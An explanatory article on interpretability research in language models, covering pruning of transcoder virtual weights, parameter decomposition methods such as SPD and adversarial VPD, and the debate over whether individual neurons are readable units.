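$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. Suppose the source is active at 1. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.026. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. The smaller weight is almost 6,000 times as effective, because the token it promotes has a real chance of being chosen. This is similar to what happens with "utions", whose weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

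Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For the same kind of weight it is

$$\mathrm{helpfulness}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big],$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. In the example with a weight of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.37 nats when token $j$ is correct and lowers it by 0.13 when it is not. If the token is correct 30% of the time, the weight's helpfulness is +0.024. If the token is correct only 20% of the time, the helpfulness is −0.026. The effectiveness is the same in both cases, since it does not depend on which token is correct.

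Helpfulness is the better measure of whether a single weight is essential, but it takes a lot of compute to calculate. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it can take a billion tokens to tell which effect is larger. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness for every weight, over about 537 million tokens, and helpfulness mostly for samples of weights. Researchers can remove a single virtual weight only in the expanded model, because deleting the connection from "IN" to "utions" in the original transformer would change other connections too.

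Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals. Sorting helps more for some units than for others. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text, which lead to the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, are already helpful. The largest weights from a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words lead to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

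A feature that activates on newlines in computer code shows how misleading the raw weights can be. Its largest positive inputs come directly from token positions, which suggests that it tracks position, but the position inputs that arrive through attention almost exactly cancel them. The researchers found an explanation in the most effective inputs that they could not have got from the largest weights. These inputs include strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature from activating on spaces and tabs. Attention supplies the evidence that the text is code.

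Across the whole model, ineffective weights have almost no helpfulness, moderately effective ones are a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective ones are all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. This makes sense, because the more often a harmful weight changes the output, the more strongly training pushes to correct it.

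### Too many weights remain

Researchers hoped that removing interference would leave a small set of readable connections. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the model's loss on new text. Before pruning, the loss was 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Virtual weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | 182 million |
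| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

Pruning by effectiveness, a score closely related to classical scores for pruning neural networks, worked far better here than removing the smallest weights. The 50 million weights left in the last row are still about 17 times as many as the original model has. When only 1% of the weights remained, roughly as many as in the original model, the pruned model performed much worse.

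A random sample of 7,765 weights suggests that this is not simply a failure of the score. In the sample, 47.6% of weights had positive average helpfulness, which is weak evidence by itself because weights with no real effect would come out positive about half the time by chance. But when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent remained, which would amount to tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model.

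Most of those weights help very little. From the sample, the researchers estimated that the top 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. The top 2.4% is about 8 million weights, which is still nearly three times the size of the original model, though that might be acceptable if each weight were easy to understand. Nobody knows how well a model with only these weights would perform, since removing many weights together can have a different effect from removing each one separately.

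Turner and colleagues suspect that no other way of scoring individual weights would do much better, but helpfulness is concentrated in so few weights that there is more room for improvement than this suggests. The toy model provides some evidence that better scores are possible. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder network with 128 features, keeping $W_{down}$ fixed during training. They learned scores for all the virtual weights together by repeatedly keeping a random number of the highest-scoring weights and adjusting the scores to reduce the loss. Their method separated real from interference weights much better than ERA or TWERA did, and removing the lowest-ranked weights even brought the loss below that of the full network. It is not yet clear whether the method would work as well on the virtual weights of a transformer.

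Even with a better score, the units may be wrong. Turner and colleagues conclude that their model is dense in this basis, meaning that describing it in terms of these tokens and features takes a great many weights. The same model could need far fewer in another basis. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and another 1,000 can begin one. Writing the rule "a new word follows the end of a word" as weights between tokens takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for "a word has ended", the rule takes only 1,000 weights into the unit and 1,000 out of it. Pruning cannot make this change, because it only removes weights between existing units.

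The transcoder could also cause some of the interference. Several of its features are polysemantic, and it does not reproduce the MLP perfectly. The expanded model adds the missing part back, but neither effectiveness nor helpfulness covers it. The attention heads may be polysemantic too. These problems don't affect the weight from "IN" to "utions", which connects two known tokens without passing through the transcoder, so interference would remain even with perfect features.

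Extending the study to ordinary language models would be difficult. The small transformer has no normalization, the step that rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. As Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021, one can merge most of this step into the neighbouring weights, but the amount of rescaling still depends on the input. The effect of a virtual weight in an ordinary model is therefore fixed only up to a factor that changes from token to token. In a model with many layers, features also affect each other indirectly, through other features and through attention, and no single weight captures these effects. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku also has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of pairs, far too many to test by removing one weight at a time.

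## The view that the weights themselves can be split into mechanisms

Supporters of parameter decomposition split up the model's original weights, because a transcoder's virtual weights are not the model's own. In their view, the weights carry out the computation and activations are only its results, so a mechanism should be a piece of the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that anyone who wants to change one behaviour has to know which weights to edit, which is hard to work out from a description of a different network.

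Such a piece does not have to be a neuron, a head or a layer. It can take a share of many individual weights, as long as all the pieces add up to the original ones. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the matrix on the left only ever receives multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the two pieces on the right are a better description of how the model uses it than its two individual weights are, even though each piece involves all four entries. On the input (3, 3), the first piece outputs (6, 6) and the second outputs (0, 0), so the first produces the whole output. On (3, −3), the second piece produces the whole output. The two individual weights look like they do separate jobs, but each of these inputs needs both. With other inputs, the split into individual weights might be better.

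Both pieces on the right have rank one, so each can be written as $u\,v^{T}$ for two vectors $u$ and $v$. Given an input, each piece outputs $u$ multiplied by the dot product of $v$ and the input.

### From APD to SPD

Dan Braun and others introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. APD split a model's weights into components, each of which was a complete set of weights for the whole model. For every input, it used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, then ran the model with only the sum of the $k$ most important ones. Training adjusted the components so that this reduced model gave the same output as the original and all the components summed to the original weights.

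*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives three reasons why APD was impractical. Each component takes up as much memory as the entire model. The user has to choose $k$ in advance, and even in toy networks with known mechanisms, APD found them only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

Their own method, SPD, appeared in June 2025. It splits each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which take far less memory than APD's components. A learned function replaces both the gradients and the choice of $k$ by estimating how much of each subcomponent can be removed on a given input. Training checks these estimates by removing random amounts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks used with APD, and in two harder ones that had been unmanageable with APD. But it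 had not been tried on a language model. It also left open how to group subcomponents into mechanisms that span several matrices, which was easy in the toy networks because the researchers already knew the correct grouping.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) brought SPD closer to working on a real language model. It first decomposed a toy transformer that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it, the same rule that continues "Aunt" with "Sally". SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit. One subcomponent was enough in every query and key matrix, while the second layer's value matrix needed 11, presumably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

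They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original model made his sport less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. The edit affected recall only from athlete to sport, since the model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf.

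Two sentences use only a small part of the model, so training can build a new, simpler circuit from the unused parts instead of finding the one the model uses. Christensen and Smith added loss terms to discourage this. Their ablations show that the directions matter for these facts, but not that the model stores the facts there. They note that earlier work found one can edit a fact in places where the model does not store it.

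### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was taken, came out in May 2026. Half of its eight developers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. VPD starts from the same rank-one subcomponents as SPD. For matrix $l$,

$$W^{l}=\sum_{c}u^{l}_{c}\,(v^{l}_{c})^{T}+\Delta^{l},$$

where $\Delta^l$ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

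A second network, the causal importance function, takes the model's activations on a text as input. At every token position, it gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the network predicts that removing the subcomponent there, completely or partly, won't change the model's output. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that this second network has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model they decomposed.

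Training tests the predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1.$$

A subcomponent with $g=1$ always has a mask of 1. With $g=0.6$ the mask can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and with $g=0$ it can be anything from 0 to 1. The leftover $\Delta^l$ always has an importance of 0. The model runs with the masked weights, and the KL divergence measures how much its output differs from the original model's output. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance function together to keep this divergence small while making the importances as low as possible.

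SPD chooses $r$ at random. VPD does this too, but it also runs an adversarial search for the values of $r$ that produce the largest divergence, repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction increases it.

### Removable together or in any combination

These ablations are partial and selective because a test that removes all the unimportant parts at once is too easy to pass. Suppose subcomponent A raises the logit of "are" by 5 and subcomponent B lowers it by 5.

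| What stays in the model | Effect on the logit of "are" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Only A | +5 |
| Only B | −5 |

B cancels A's effect on the output, so removing both changes nothing. If we only ever removed them together, we would conclude that neither matters on this input. In VPD, giving both an importance of 0 would allow masks that keep A and remove B, which shifts the logit by 5. Giving only A an importance of 1 does not help, because the masks can still remove B. So both have to count as important.

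The weaker test also allows decompositions that explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and has an importance of 0 on all the others, and one last component makes the sum come out right. This lookup table gives perfect outputs when all the supposedly unimportant components are removed, but it fails when some of the other texts' components are left in. Building a general account of a model from explanations of single inputs requires ruling out such cases, because the parts that explain one input must not disturb the explanation of another.

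Random masks are a weak check of this. Suppose there are 100 pairs like A and B, all with an importance of 0, and in each pair one component changes the same logit by +0.1 and the other by −0.1. With random masks, the errors mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.4. An adversarial search for the worst mask keeps every positive effect and removes every negative one, which moves the logit by 10. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial search, they found masks that made its outputs worse than random guessing.

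The same example shows how a worst-case test can be too strict. In a model with superposition, inactive circuits add a little interference that mostly cancels out. If the search could tailor its masks to each input, it would keep only the interference of one sign, and every inactive circuit would wrongly appear to matter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition using the same values of $r$ for all the texts in a batch, so that the search has to find flaws that recur across texts. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations somebody might realistically want to perform, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

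### The five loss terms

VPD's training loss is a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, $F_c$ is the sum of $g^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over all tokens in a batch, where $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training.

| Term | What it penalizes | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | One can usually remove unimportant subcomponents safely |
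| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks found | The same holds for the worst combinations |
| Importance minimality | $\sum_c F_c$ | Each token needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency minimality | $\sum_c F_c\log_2(1+F_c)$ | Each subcomponent does one simple job |
| Leftover penalty | The squared entries of $\Delta^l$ | The subcomponents sum to the original matrices |

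The frequency term discourages a subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs, which is possible even when it is rank-one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to do one job when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Suppose a subcomponent does two such jobs, each on 500 tokens. Splitting it in two leaves the importance term at 1,000 (500 + 500) but lowers the frequency term from about 9,970 to about 8,970, so training favors the split. The researchers chose this formula largely by trial and error and say that a better one may exist.

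### What the method found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, which they had trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention layers and MLPs, but not the embedding or unembedding. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average 205 of those in use (2.1%) were active at each token position.

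How well these subcomponents reproduce the model depends on the masks. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

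For comparison, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder left 10% by this measure. VPD replaces nearly the whole model at once, although that model is far smaller than GPT-4.

The adversarial test is less encouraging. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and to 40 after 320, when the output had almost nothing in common with the original. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore ruins the model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, for the reason above, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable.

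Most subcomponents seem to respond to a recognisable kind of text. In one test, a language model was given several passages on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD showed less feature splitting than the transcoders did. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is what one would expect if the lookup-table argument is right, since VPD gains nothing from adding narrower versions of an existing mechanism.

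VPD also needed fewer active units than transcoders to reach a given loss, but the comparison was not quite fair because VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to reproduce the final output as well, VPD no longer had a clear lead. In one setting the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, while VPD, keeping every subcomponent with an importance above 0, raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all the settings.

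These transcoders were fragile, however. Some had been trained on the original model's activations at every layer, and the loss rose by about 3 when they received activations containing earlier transcoders' errors. They had apparently learned to produce the right output under one set of conditions without imitating the individual MLPs. VPD's stability is stronger evidence in its favor than its lead in the first comparison.

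Repeating the decomposition from different random starts gave only moderately similar results. The best matches between the write directions of two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. The researchers reply that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

### Attention computations that span several heads

Decomposing attention is where VPD adds most to the earlier methods. Once a head's query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents, its attention score for two positions is a sum over pairs of subcomponents. For head $h$, with $x_t$ and $x_s$ as the activations at the two positions,

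$$\text{score}^{h}_{t,s}=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_t)\,\big(u^{h}_c\cdot R_{t-s}\,u^{h}_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_s).$$

Here $c$ indexes query subcomponents, $c'$ indexes key subcomponents, and $R_{t-s}$ is a rotation that encodes the distance between the positions. The first and last factors indicate whether the two subcomponents respond to these tokens. The middle factor measures how strongly the pair interacts at this distance. It can differ from head to head, so a single pair can direct attention in several heads at once.

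Bushnaq and colleagues found such a pair in the model's second attention layer. One head there attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head, but several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. The pair consists of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on more than 96% of tokens, which interact most strongly at short distances in several of these heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The functional unit here is the pair, and each head contains only part of it. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the recent tokens, though the evidence for this is weak.

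A more selective example involves phrases like "there is" and "it seems". One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" almost everywhere, but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. This is because it interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The mechanism is crude and sometimes directs attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

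### Small circuits that look too good

The researchers also traced how subcomponents work together on single prompts. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction twice, once with the adversarial search and once by removing everything outside the circuit.

Simple removal left six subcomponents in two readable paths. One path carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next position, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns that could follow it more likely. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original. But when the adversarial search could put back any of the discarded subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The circuit found with the adversarial search had 150 subcomponents and still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under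 the same attack.

The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but they leave out everything that favours other words and whatever counteracts it. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, which mostly tests a circuit by removing everything else at once. Their small circuits can still be informative. Simple removal also left six subcomponents for "The prince lost", and when the researchers ran those six on the sentence about the princess, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns unless something indicates a woman. Nobody has yet explained the full 150-subcomponent circuit.

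### Editing emoticons by hand

If subcomponents are real mechanisms, people should be able to change a behaviour by changing one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Because a colon usually has nothing to do with emoticons, they chose a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons but has little or no activity on the same character elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with the one that raises the logit of "o".

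The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more across other text. The LoRA examples also came from the decomposition, since the researchers had picked tokens on which the emoticon subcomponent was important. They call this demonstration cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents. It shows that editing a single subcomponent can have the expected effect, but not yet that this is a better way to edit models.

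### A cheaper rival

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, split weight matrices without training an importance function. Their method (SWD) approximates a matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ in which most entries of both factors are zero. It looks for

$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with at most }K\text{ nonzero entries in }A\text{ and }B\text{ together},$$

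where $h$ is an activation vector that the matrix receives. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one unit, as in VPD, but this unit reads from only a few coordinates and writes to only a few. A version that uses no text at all simply makes $AB$ as close to $W$ as possible.

For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, SWD came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while the trained methods needed about a million. On four tasks, including the one with Mary and John, its circuits needed fewer connections than those built from transcoders or from a modified version of VPD. The original VPD never reproduced the matrix well enough to be included in this comparison. However, counting connections favours SWD because VPD does nothing to make its read and write directions sparse. Yan and colleagues also used VPD on a single matrix, whereas its developers decomposed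 a whole model.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once, the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Fine-tuning the remaining entries lowered it to 3.44. But they fine-tuned the model to predict text well, not to match GPT-2, so it may no longer work the way GPT-2 does. In the largest model they tested, which has 27 billion weights, they replaced one matrix.

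SWD also constrains its units less than VPD does. It requires sparse connections, but it does not require each input to use only a few units, or test whether the other units can be removed in any combination. The researchers examined six units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They describe their circuits as local and non-unique, and recommend the method as a way to find hypotheses that takes little compute.

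### Objections to parameter decomposition

VPD has only worked on a very small model, a limitation that Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. They hope to scale it up with a better adversarial search and a better importance function. They also suggest decomposing a model only on the kind of text somebody wants to study, which should take less compute. Until someone decomposes a much larger model, we won't know whether the method's compute requirements or reconstruction errors grow too quickly with model size.

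VPD is also sensitive to its settings, one of the problems SPD was supposed to solve. Applying it to a new model usually means adjusting six settings, three of which need extensive tuning. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active. The developers have published a detailed recipe and report that the number of subcomponents matters much less, as long as it is large enough. The recipe helps people run the method, but not determine which of several plausible settings gives the true mechanisms.

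A more fundamental worry is that the method assumes what it is supposed to find, which is that a network is modular, with different inputs using different parts of it. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that no method could split a network without this property into functional units. This is a fair reason to make the assumption, but not evidence that it holds. The average of 205 active subcomponents per token is some evidence for it, although training pushes that number down and the reconstruction is imperfect. Importance is probably also a matter of degree. The researchers suggest that a future version could rank subcomponents by how much they affect the output, letting users choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

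Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but the original idea was that a mechanism could span several. VPD's final step therefore groups subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens. In one case, it combined subcomponents from two attention layers that all respond to opening angle brackets. The researchers have rarely used this step so far, because they found most subcomponents understandable on their own, and they did not tune it carefully. It also compares importances only at the same token position. The query and key parts of a mechanism that copies a word from earlier in the text might never be important at the same position, so the step could fail to group them.

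Even a perfect grouping would leave part of the computation unexplained, because VPD splits the matrices on either side of an MLP's nonlinearity but not the nonlinearity, where the effects of different subcomponents combine. Bushnaq and colleagues summarise these interactions in their circuits using gradients, which hold only for the prompt being studied. Early tests suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could have been, but a full explanation would have to cover what happens at each neuron.

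## The view that ordinary neurons are already the units

Neurons are the most obvious candidate, since they are already in the model and nobody has to train a second network to find them. Most researchers gave up on them after studies, including two from 2023, found that few neurons were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median autoencoder feature scored 12. An OpenAI project that explained neurons automatically found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

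Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, has changed his mind. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) set off a dispute that was still unresolved in early December. Some of the best evidence for neurons as units predates the essay and depends on measuring them in the right place.

### What a neuron computes in current models

Most recent language models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. For a neuron with gate weights $w_{gate}$, input weights $w_{in}$ and output weights $w_{out}$,

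$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x),\qquad \text{contribution to the stream}=a\,w_{out}.$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers close to 0, so the gate reading determines whether the neuron is active. When the neuron is active, the input reading determines the sign of its activation. For example, SiLU turns a gate reading of 3 into 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 if the input reading is 2 and −5.7 if it is −2. SiLU turns a gate reading of −3 into −0.14, so an input reading of 2 gives an activation of only about −0.28.

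A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in two ways, which researchers call its poles. It adds a multiple of $w_{out}$ to the stream at the positive pole and subtracts one at the negative pole. The text affects only the size and sign of the multiple, since $w_{out}$ is fixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because researchers also steer models by adding fixed vectors to the stream.

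### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb after phrases like "The parents". They scored every unit by its effect on the gap between the two verbs' logits, using pairs of phrases that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit and mean-ablated the rest.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoder features used the MLP's output, after the output weights have mixed the neurons together. One active neuron changes nearly all of the 4,096 coordinates of this model's residual stream, so a circuit made of those coordinates needs many of them. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

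Circuits made of autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller, and the remaining gap came from the scoring method. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one phrase to its value on the other and averages the gradients, which is noisy in deep models. RelP instead takes a single gradient in a simplified copy of the model, where each nonlinearity becomes a fixed multiplier, and halves the credit that passes back through a product. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, a plain gradient credits each factor with the full 6, for a total of 12, while RelP credits each with 3.

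With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, about as good as circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues tested these circuits in the original model, so RelP's simplifications affect only which neurons they chose. The model has about 459,000 neurons, although the same neuron at two token positions counts as two of the 200. The connections are much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

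They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. Their method found 257 important neurons. By hand, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups like the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the descriptions fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the group for Dallas responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that promotes "Austin" is described as responding to words ending in "un". But suppressing the Texas group made the model name other state capitals, as one would expect, and changing any group except the one for "state" changed the top answer. Adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of a set of 50 such questions.

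So some individual neurons have functions that people can state and test. This doesn't show that most do, because the 23 were chosen from 257 for their descriptions. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Li and Subramani found that the neurons in a circuit also change a lot from one example to the next.

### Arbitrary packing or gradual growth

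Anyone who holds that neurons are readable has to explain why so many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. Under superposition, the combination of features in a neuron could be arbitrary, so knowing one feature would not help predict the others.

Cammarata thinks the combinations of things a neuron responds to nearly always make sense. He describes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things. One language model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

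Cammarata's case rests partly on reinterpreting the evidence that first persuaded people, himself included, that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to 高 (2026), a Chinese trade-press report titled *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, he now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the spray from fireboats also activate it, and round shapes suppress it. The older method of interpreting neurons generated an image that would activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training set had so many pictures of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images and misled the people interpreting them.

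Cammarata also takes back his interpretation of a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which introduced many researchers to the idea of superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the model were storing it there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. In his account, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which helps the model recognise both cars and dogs.

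He then retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller models represented broader categories. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for cars in general where a larger model had several for particular kinds of car.

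In the most extreme test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the model from scratch. All ten were readable, and one took over the function of ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues overlapped only if they were rarely active. Curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, so we would expect little superposition in that layer anyway. A better test would reduce the number of neurons in a layer whose features are rare.

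AlexNet, another early image model, provides evidence against this view. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. Cammarata would presumably blame AlexNet's old architecture, since he also blames InceptionV1's architecture for its messy last layers.

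For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about nine in ten poles have one main function, often together with smaller functions that grew out of it. About 7% combine two related functions, and he can't yet explain the other 2% to 4%. He warns against taking these figures as precise. They depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard for success have all changed.

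Recursive generalization is hard to refute after the fact, because almost any two things can be connected in enough steps. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that responds first to rapeseed flowers and eventually to broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. A neuron's history is better evidence than a plausible story about its final state, since the theory predicts that the neuron starts responding to new things one at a time, each close to an earlier one. Cammarata says this prediction has held everywhere he has looked. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and that description seems right for now.

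### Testing descriptions of neurons

Cammarata and others at Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers each consist of many small MLPs called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations for each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, roughly the top 3% at each pole.

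Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output on different texts. They grouped similar traces into "modes". Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

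AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

| Test | What a language model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether a passage will activate the neuron | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token, to replace the real one | Undoes 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
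| Writing inputs | Writes text that should activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The detection score is less impressive than it looks, because random passages make the test easy. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado only in addresses. The description "Colorado" is too broad, but it would still rule out nearly all random passages, because few mention Colorado. A harder test would use passages that mention Colorado without activating the neuron.

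Simulation is a more demanding test because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that. A score of 73% means that the simulated activations undo about 0.0058. However, both this result and the writing test concern strong activations, where the descriptions work best. The writing test also shows only that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, not everything that does.

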